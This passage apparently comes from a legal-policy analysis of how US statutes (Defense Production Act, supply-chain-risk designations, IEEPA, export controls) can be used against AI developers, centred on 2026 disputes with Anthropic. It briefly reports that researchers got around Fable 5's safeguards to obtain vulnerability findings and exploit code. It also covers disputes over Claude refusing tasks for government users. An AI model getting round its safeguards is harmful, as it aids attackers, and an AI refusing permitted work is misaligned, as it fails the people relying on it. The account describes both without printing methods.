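A developer or provider could object that a large diversion amounts to controlling a civilian market, which requires findings of scarcity and unmet need. If the government could have bought the capacity at the market price, it would struggle to show that it had no other way to meet its needs. Officials could point out that the clause on civilian markets covers only a "material", while the allocation clause lists materials, services and facilities separately. Congress may therefore have left services out of the requirement for findings, so renting out computing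 power might not trigger it, though physical chips would still count as a material.

The company could also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property, or argue that the allocation power had lapsed through long disuse. Paying market rates would answer much of the Fifth Amendment argument, and FEMA's use of the power in 2020 weakens the argument from disuse. Baker thought allocation might be more appropriate in an emergency, such as a conflict or a decisive breakthrough by another country. The government would probably win a legal challenge in those conditions.

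### Whether Title I can forbid a release or a training run

All these demands require a company to supply something, but officials worried that a model is dangerous would want the company to withhold the model. Section 101 does not mention prohibition, so officials would have to argue that the power to "allocate" includes a power to prohibit.

Their best argument is that allocating a good to one buyer always means refusing it to another. When the government reserves copper for ammunition, other manufacturers go without, and FEMA's rule on masks and gloves was in effect a conditional export ban. The Commerce Department's allocation regulations also provide for directives, which can require a company to refrain from an action, including producing an item. An official might try to use a directive to stop a training run, or might allocate computing power on condition that nobody uses it for training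 runs above a certain size.

But the wartime and pandemic restrictions kept scarce goods for those who needed them more. Stopping a model's release does not leave the armed forces with any more copies of it. Officials could argue that serving the public would use up chips the military needed, which might justify limiting the volume of service, but not withholding the model because it was dangerous. A court already wary of broad claims under vague wording would have good reason to reject using the act to withhold a model on those grounds.

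Title I applies more easily to a training run because the run uses scarce chips. A run of 10^26 operations that takes 29 days on 100,000 H100 chips would take 58 days if the government took half the chips for its own work, and about 289 days if it took nine tenths of them. Title I could therefore delay a run for months without prohibiting it. But the government would have to pay for the capacity and have a genuine use for it. A judge who learned that the chips were idle would probably conclude that the order was a disguised ban.

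Title I gives officials strong power to redirect a developer's output, but their power to stop it is uncertain and indirect. A veto share that listed releases or large training runs as reserved matters would let the government block them directly.

### Objections in Congress and the act's renewal

The February dispute came up in Congress in March 2026, when the House Financial Services Committee considered its DPA bill. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology in situations that could harm US citizens. He argued that Anthropic had asked for reasonable guardrails and that the Pentagon had responded by threatening to cut it off from government sales. The committee rejected the amendment 25 to 16, along party lines.

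Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, called the amendment "out of place" in a law that usually has bipartisan support. He also said Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI and should not settle it in a single amendment. Hill worried about undercutting government authority, but also said the act should be about managing scarcity. The threat against Anthropic fits that purpose poorly, since the Pentagon could already buy the product and wanted different terms.

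Liccardo's amendment concerned blacklisting, so its defeat does not show that the committee wanted to compel AI companies to sell. Republicans had criticized Biden's reporting rule as overreach, Rozenshtein recalls, although the rule was far milder than the order Hegseth threatened. Rozenshtein objects that Congress should write the rules for military AI instead of leaving them to be settled under a Cold War production law.

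The committee's bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would limit the priority power to certain emergencies and disasters. That would make a threat like Hegseth's harder to carry out, because a disagreement over contract terms does not obviously count as one. But the president declares national emergencies himself, which weakens the restriction. The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI, and raise the maximum fine for refusing an information demand from $10,000 to $100,000.

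Congress instead extended the existing act through a stopgap funding law, which moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The text in the Congressional Record shows no other change to the DPA. The Senate passed the measure 90 to 6 on August 8 and the House passed it 370 to 48 on September 1, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. It became law the next day. The president therefore kept the Title I powers that Hegseth had threatened to use in February.

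Four days before the December 11 deadline, Congress had not settled the act's future. Cohen (2026), in *BGOV Budget*, reported on December 7 that negotiators had ended the weekend without a funding deal, and that the texts of the funding bill and the annual defense bill would probably appear that day. Either bill could carry another extension. Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, had proposed adding to the defense bill the whole DPA Modernization Act, which would both renew and narrow Title I. If Congress passed neither an extension nor the Modernization Act in time, Title I would lapse for the second time in fourteen months, and a developer that received a new order during the gap could challenge the president's authority to issue it.

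## Government purchasing and exclusion from the supply chain

The government also buys AI systems, so it can set contract terms or buy from another company. In some cases it can make its other suppliers stop using a product. The Trump administration tried all three measures against Anthropic. It first demanded new contract terms, and it excluded the company after dropping its threat of an order under the Defense Production Act. Two federal courts reviewed the administration's conduct and reached opposite conclusions.

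### From contract terms to exclusion

Contract terms are the mildest form of this pressure. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In fall 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

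On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to every AI supplier in his "any lawful use" memorandum, in which he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". He did not have to find that any supplier was dangerous, because a buyer can set its own terms and a supplier can decline the sale. But a rule for every contract puts more pressure on a developer than one hard negotiation, because the developer cannot expect better terms from another office in the same department.

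Amodei told the department that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department could have accepted that offer. In July 2025 it had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It could have let the agreement run out in 2027 or ended it sooner, since federal contracts usually allow the government to terminate for its own convenience. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) calls non-renewal a routine decision, open to any buyer who dislikes a vendor's terms. Lin agreed that the department is free to choose its AI vendor.

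Non-renewal would not have stopped other defense contractors from building Claude into the products they sold to the department, which the government's lawyers gave as a reason for going further. Lin answered that the ordinary rules already deal with subcontractors. Officials can suspend or debar a company, after which contractors need a compelling reason to give it a subcontract above $45,000. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf items, which might include the ordinary version of Claude, so the government's objection has some force. Another relevant limit, as Endrias and Rozenshtein point out, is that procurement regulations allow debarment only to protect the government, not to punish a company.

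### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

Two statutes authorize supply-chain-risk designations, which exclude a company as both a supplier and a subcontractor. The older, 10 U.S.C. 3252, comes from the defense authorization act for 2011 and is specific to the Defense Department. The newer, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas explained and applied it in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

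| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct feared | Sabotage, malicious introduction of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious introduction of unwanted functions, data extraction, or other manipulation |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Covered information technology products and the data on them |
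| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to reduce the risk, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings |
| Notice to the company | None required by the statute | Before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Effect | Excludes the company as a contractor or subcontractor on covered systems | Bars the agency's contracts with the company and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
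| Court | Federal district court, unless the government limits disclosure of its reasons | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

Section 3252 gives the company no hearing, but the secretary must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Department regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

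If the government limits disclosure of its reasons on national security grounds, section 3252 also bars courts from reviewing its action. Endrias and Rozenshtein expected courts to hear Anthropic's challenge anyway, partly because courts usually still hear constitutional claims despite such clauses and partly because Hegseth had already published his reasons on social media. The department later filed its whole record on the public docket.

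The government had barely used either statute before 2026. Endrias and Rozenshtein found one publicly reported case, a September 2025 order under the 2018 act against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. The order applied only to contracts with the intelligence agencies. They knew of no American company that had been designated and no court decision interpreting either statute.

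### The measures against Anthropic

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. His ultimatum expired at 5:00 p.m. on February 27.

Trump announced his ban on Anthropic's products, with its six-month phase-out, on social media about an hour before the deadline. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defense. Lin called this a secondary boycott.

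The formal justification came afterward. On March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page memorandum that called the company a "hostile party". Hegseth made the formal determination under both statutes on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by September 1, and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts.

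Michael was still negotiating on the morning of March 4, when he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here". If he believed his own memorandum, he was about to sign a contract with a company that might sabotage military software. It seems more likely that the department was using the designation, at least partly, to get better terms.

Trump's wider ban had less legal support than the designation. Section 3252 does not apply to other agencies. Endrias and Rozenshtein write that the 2018 act allows exclusion across the government only if the secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence each issue an order, after an interagency process and 30 days' notice to the company. They saw no sign that this had happened. Agencies complied with the ban anyway, many within hours. The General Services Administration suspended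 Anthropic's models on a shared federal platform, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully by cutting ties with Anthropic on these orders. But Judge Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked authority. A president who gave notice and had a reason unrelated to speech might therefore have more success with a similar ban.

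### Contractors and rival developers

Contractors reacted before anyone had settled what the law required of them. Several law firms suggested that defense contractors might do best to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model on nonmilitary work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

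Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent and cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. The estimate comes from the company's own executives, but the government did not rebut it. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Even if "multiple billions" means only $2 billion, the estimated loss for 2026 is about 20 times the agreement's annual value.

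The boycott could have done more damage if contractors had obeyed Hegseth's post literally. Amazon and Google are large Pentagon contractors and also supply Anthropic's cloud computing, as Endrias and Rozenshtein note, so Anthropic would have lost the computers it needs to operate. Congress enacted comparable restrictions on the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, but the government conceded in court that no statute authorized the boycott of Anthropic, though it never withdrew the post. Lin also recognized that the department could quietly enforce the boycott by denying future contracts to companies that ignored it.

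xAI had already accepted the department's terms for classified work. The day after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced a classified contract of its own. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and contained more guardrails than Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein were unsure how much these limits meant. The published wording may tie them to existing law and department policy, which the government can change at any time. In that case OpenAI had more or less accepted "all lawful uses". If the limits were real, the department was punishing Anthropic for terms it accepted from a competitor. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater".

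### What counts as a supply chain risk

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had used two statutes, and it filed both cases on March 9. Lin suspended the ban, the boycott and the section 3252 designation on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during an active conflict. As a result, for most of 2026 civilian agencies could use Claude while the Pentagon's exclusion under section 4713 remained in force.

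Lin issued a final ruling on August 27, siding with Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The D.C. Circuit issued its final ruling on September 25, siding with the department 2 to 1. Judge Neomi Rao joined Katsas's opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacking, not a supplier's open refusal to accept a contract term. Congress passed it because it feared that hostile suppliers would introduce counterfeit parts or malicious code, and the statute requires that the risk come from an "adversary". Michael had argued in a memorandum that Anthropic's restrictions gave it an "operational veto" and that this met the definition. Lin found no link between that complaint and the sabotage the law describes. She wrote that an IT vendor does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

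The D.C. Circuit was interpreting Section 4713, which is worded more broadly. It applies when anyone might sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" or "disrupt" its use, among other things. Anthropic argued that this described people with hostile intent. The majority disagreed, saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, quotes the majority's definitions: to "manipulate" means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" means "to decline to grant or allow". Neither mentions motive. On this reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse a task meets the definition even if it acts openly and means well, because it is controlling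 how the product works and denying customers that task.

Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation but read the legislative history differently, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She also objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable poses a certainty of manipulation, not just a risk.

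Henderson seems to have the better argument. The majority is right that "any person" is broader than "an adversary", but the words before "otherwise manipulate" describe saboteurs and thieves, and courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. Under the majority's reading, an official could also find that almost any leading developer, not only Anthropic, posed a supply chain risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The main remaining check would be the required finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to the department on national security.

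### The department's case on reliability

The department's concern about reliability does not depend on any legal definition. A commander needs to know whether a system will work as intended. At a hearing in the California case, a government lawyer said the department worried that Anthropic would go beyond raising objections and alter the software so that it did not work as expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

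Katsas accepted a version of this concern. He cited Anthropic's account of how it trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which the company calls a constitution. He added that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and that there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

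Lin's account of similar events is much less alarming. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor, had questioned a use of Claude. The record did not show why, and before the designation Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

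The department's technical argument changed during the litigation. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests each new model before approving it. The government did not dispute either claim. It then said its true concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

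Some risk remains after that concession, because nobody can test a model on every situation it will meet in a war, and a trained refusal could appear at a bad moment. The department could reasonably prefer a supplier whose model refuses less. But that is a reason to choose one product over another, whether or not Anthropic is hostile.

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, said a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Katsas took a similar view, writing that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks. This argument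 about authority is a good reason to let the department refuse Anthropic's terms, but it gives less support to banning Anthropic from the work of other suppliers, unless Claude could affect the department through them.

### Retaliation and notice

The courts also disagreed on the constitutional question, and differences between the statutes do not explain that disagreement. The government may refuse to buy from a company over a contract term, but it may not punish the company for criticizing the government. Both courts therefore had to decide what had motivated the department.

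Judge Lin found that the government had acted because of Anthropic's criticism. The two restrictions had been in place throughout the department's use of Claude. In that time the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, and it raised no concern about the company's supply chain until after the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. The government argued that it would have done the same to a company that refused its terms without criticising it publicly. Lin thought the evidence suggested otherwise, since private negotiations had stayed cordial and continued after the designation.

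The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. That finding would be more convincing if the department had only ended its contract. A dispute over two clauses does not explain why Hegseth tried to bar defense contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. But the section 4713 exclusion was narrower, so the majority could more plausibly treat it as a purchasing decision.

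Lin held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government labeled it a security risk and excluded it from federal work. Michael's memorandum contained a basic error about Anthropic's access to deployed models, and the company could have corrected it in a short reply. The department had shown no urgency that would justify skipping this step, since it was willing to keep using Claude for another six months. It had also left out steps that section 3252 requires. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

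The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the department notified Anthropic promptly after the decision and then let it contest the exclusion. The docket shows that Anthropic had received the department's decision on reconsideration by June 4, three months after the determination, which is a long time for a supplier whose customers are deciding whether to leave.

### The rehearing petition

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026) summarizes the petition. Anthropic argues that the majority's definition gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. It says Hegseth justified the lack of advance notice in one sentence about urgency, and that the majority wrongly treated the omission as harmless.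 It also relies on Lin's finding of direct evidence of retaliation.

The due process argument may be the strongest. In August the D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's labeling of Hesai, a technology firm, as a "Chinese military company". It held that the government must give notice and unclassified evidence before it applies such a label, unless it makes a specific showing of urgency. The court has applied a similar rule to groups designated as foreign terrorist organizations. Anthropic says the September ruling gives an American company less protection than those groups receive.

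The court had not acted on the petition by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings. If it grants a full rehearing, it will ordinarily vacate the panel's judgment, and the broad reading of "manipulate" would lose its force as precedent for the time being. Until then, the department can continue to exclude Anthropic under section 4713 despite the company's victory in California.

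### What purchasing power can reach

Exclusion is quick. Hegseth went from a social media post to a formal determination under two statutes in four days, and customers began to react even sooner. Anthropic got an injunction in California less than three weeks after suing, but it waited more than six months for a final ruling in the D.C. Circuit and then lost. A smaller developer that depended on defense work might have run out of money or given in by then.

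The threat is strongest against a company that wants to sell to the government or its contractors, but even such a company may not agree to the government's terms. Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite the risk of losing billions of dollars in revenue. Lin thought the measures were meant to make a public example of the company. If so, they may have had more effect on rivals that never received an ultimatum than on Anthropic, though that would be hard to measure.

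A developer that sells mainly to consumers, or to businesses with no federal work, has much less to lose. Section 4713 covers an agency's purchases and the subcontracts that serve them, so it does not stop a defense contractor from using an excluded model in its private business. The developer could still suffer if its cloud provider or investors decided that dealing with it was unwise, but neither statute lets the government order them to stay away. The government pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue in spring 2026 as proof that the measures had done little harm. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company, so the figures do not show how a developer would do under the full measures.

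Neither statute lets the government stop a developer from training or releasing a model. On April 7, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity. The company chose to limit access, and the designation gave officials no say in that decision. Several agencies wanted to use Mythos. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials on April 17, and according to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model. If officials had thought Mythos too dangerous to release, they could have refused to buy it, but Anthropic could still have sold it to everyone else.

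## Emergency economic powers and export controls

Unlike the purchasing measures, an export control kept Anthropic from selling a model to private customers for almost three weeks. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Export controls now have their own statute, but for most of the period from 1994 to 2018 they depended on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a broader law that a president could also try to use on a developer directly.

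### How IEEPA works

Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977 to limit what presidents could do in peacetime under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. To use IEEPA, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Courts have hardly ever questioned a president's finding that such a threat exists, so the requirement is easier to meet than its wording suggests.

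The declaration gives the president power over foreign exchange and over property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". He can investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in that property. He can also block it, which leaves the owner with legal title but stops anyone from moving or using the property without a license. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of the resulting sanctions programs.

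The exemptions include "information or informational materials" such as books, films and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption to block parts of the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok. A developer could say that a model's answers are information too, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats that as arguable. But OFAC applies the exemption only to material that already exists, and a chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks. The developer would have to persuade a court that OFAC reads the exemption too narrowly.

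An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which presidents do almost routinely. They have renewed the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. An IEEPA program, unlike the DPA, therefore never needs Congress to renew it.

The penalties are also far heavier than the DPA's. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The government can also impose civil fines without proving intent, up to a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger.

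### The need for a foreign interest

If an American company with American owners trains a model in Texas and sells it to a hospital in Ohio, IEEPA gives the president no power over the training or the sale, however dangerous he thinks the model is. But few frontier developers are purely domestic, and a president could use the act to regulate their foreign connections.

The president could freeze a foreign investor's shares in a developer. This would hurt the investor more than the developer, because OFAC's rules extend the freeze to a company only when sanctioned owners together hold at least half of it. CFIUS already reviews many foreign investments before they happen. The president could also bar the developer from serving customers in a particular country, as OFAC's Russia sanctions already do for certain cloud-based services. A ban on dealings with that country's nationals could also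 affect employees on work visas.

The government can also reach AI developers through their cloud providers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department, relying on an IEEPA emergency about foreign hackers, proposed to make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who were training powerful models. Such a rule could affect a developer that rents its chips even if the government never gave that developer an order.

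The reach of "any interest" is less certain. After the attacks of September 11, the government froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois. The charity argued that no foreigner had an interest in its property because an American corporation owned it. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2002 because the money was meant to benefit people abroad. An official could try a similar argument about a developer with foreign shareholders or large foreign contracts, but it would be much weaker, since a customer who pays for a service does not normally have a stake in the seller's other property.

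Harvard Law Review's essay concludes that IEEPA would have given the June order an even weaker legal basis than export law. One problem is IEEPA's exemption for information. Another is that the most relevant existing emergency, declared in Executive Order 13873, concerns foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology. President Trump designed it to keep foreign products out of the country, so it would be an odd basis for restricting the export of an American one.

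### The tariff ruling

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. Trump had relied on two words in the act, "regulate" and "importation". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that those words could not support a power to tax imports from any country at any rate, which no earlier president had claimed under the act in almost fifty years.

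The majority disagreed about part of the reasoning. Roberts and two other justices relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear wording from Congress. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. A developer could therefore win a similar case without persuading a majority of the court to apply the doctrine to an emergency statute.

The ruling does not affect the act's express powers. A president can still prohibit transactions with a foreign customer or freeze a foreign investor's property. He would have more trouble arguing that "regulate" includes a power Congress did not list, such as charging a fee on foreign use of American models or licensing every release because foreigners might use it. The Court's method also matters outside IEEPA, because it gives judges a recent reason to be suspicious when an agency claims a large new power under words it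 has read more narrowly for decades. The June order fits that description fairly well.

### A wartime power over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (unrelated to section 706 of the DPA) lets the president close any facility for wire communication, or have the government take it over and compensate the owner, once he proclaims a war or the threat of one. Congress added this power over wires in January 1942, after Pearl Harbor, and no president appears to have used it on the internet. The power probably does not cover AI services. The act defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signs and sounds, together with the facilities and services incidental to it. An official could argue that a data center is such a facility because customers reach the model by cable. The developer would reply that its chips compute the answer and someone else's network transmits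 it. The president might avoid this argument by ordering the network operator to disconnect the data center, but he would still need a war or a threat of war.

### Licenses and letters to a single company

The government can impose export controls without declaring a national emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gave the controls a permanent legal basis. The previous statute, from 1979, had lapsed repeatedly, and presidents had used IEEPA to keep the rules in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which surveyed AI developers in 2024, administers the controls through the Export Administration Regulations.

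Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item's technical characteristics, destination, end user and end use, as the Justice Department (2026) explained in a January court filing. The exporter normally looks the item up on a published list and applies to BIS if the list requires a license for that destination.

The regulations also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". This rule covers an engineer on a work visa but not a lawful permanent resident.

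BIS can restrict exports of an item that is not on the list by sending an individual company an "is informed" letter, a confidential written notice that the company now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment that a new regulation normally involves. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

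The company has fewer ways to challenge a decision by BIS than one by most other agencies. ECRA exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually rely on when they sue over a federal decision, so a challenger would mainly have to show that BIS exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. The maximum criminal penalty for each violation is a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, the same as under IEEPA.

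### The order on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable was available to the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

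Accounts differ on what officials asked for before sending an order. An administration official said officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such request and describes only "verbal evidence" of a narrow way around the safeguards.

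The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes this wording from a copy seen by Bloomberg. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and would last until further notice. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

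Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. That is close to the wording of the regulation he cited. He gave no supporting facts, and his department declined to comment. The official who spoke to Axios said instead that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. If that was the real purpose, officials were using an export rule to delay a release while they prepared their defenses.

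Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable and Mythos for all users that night. Its other models stayed available.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | On general release | With a small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | Back for certain US organizations |
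| June 30 | License requirement withdrawn | License requirement withdrawn |
| July 1 | Back worldwide | Back, with talks continuing on wider partner access |

The company called the order disproportionate. It later tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. The company ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. But the government published no tests of its own, and Sacks's description of a working "cyber weapon" is hard to reconcile with a demonstration that Haiku could produce.

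Rozenshtein notes that the order looked personal because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and because Hegseth publicly celebrated, saying that events had vindicated the Pentagon's decision to expel the company. But the Commerce Department negotiated with Anthropic from the start and withdrew the order fairly quickly, which one would not expect if the only aim was to punish.

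### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, exempting Mythos 5 for a list of organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as saying that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable, the model the Amazon researchers had tested, remained unavailable.

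Lutnick withdrew the whole license requirement on June 30, after the order had lasted 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reproduces his post, in which he cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company said the classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If officials accepted that view of the old safeguards, the need for the order is less clear.

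The department also got promises about future models. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. In its announcement, the company promised designated government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, a dedicated technical staff to help test them, and a significant share of computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the company described other parts as new proposals.

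### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, which is part of ECRA, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license because of the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both provisions presuppose that there is an item to control and that the company is exporting it, and the order was open to challenge on each point.

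The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that the letter did not identify any such item. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule to control model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025. According to Mayer Brown, the letter would be the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

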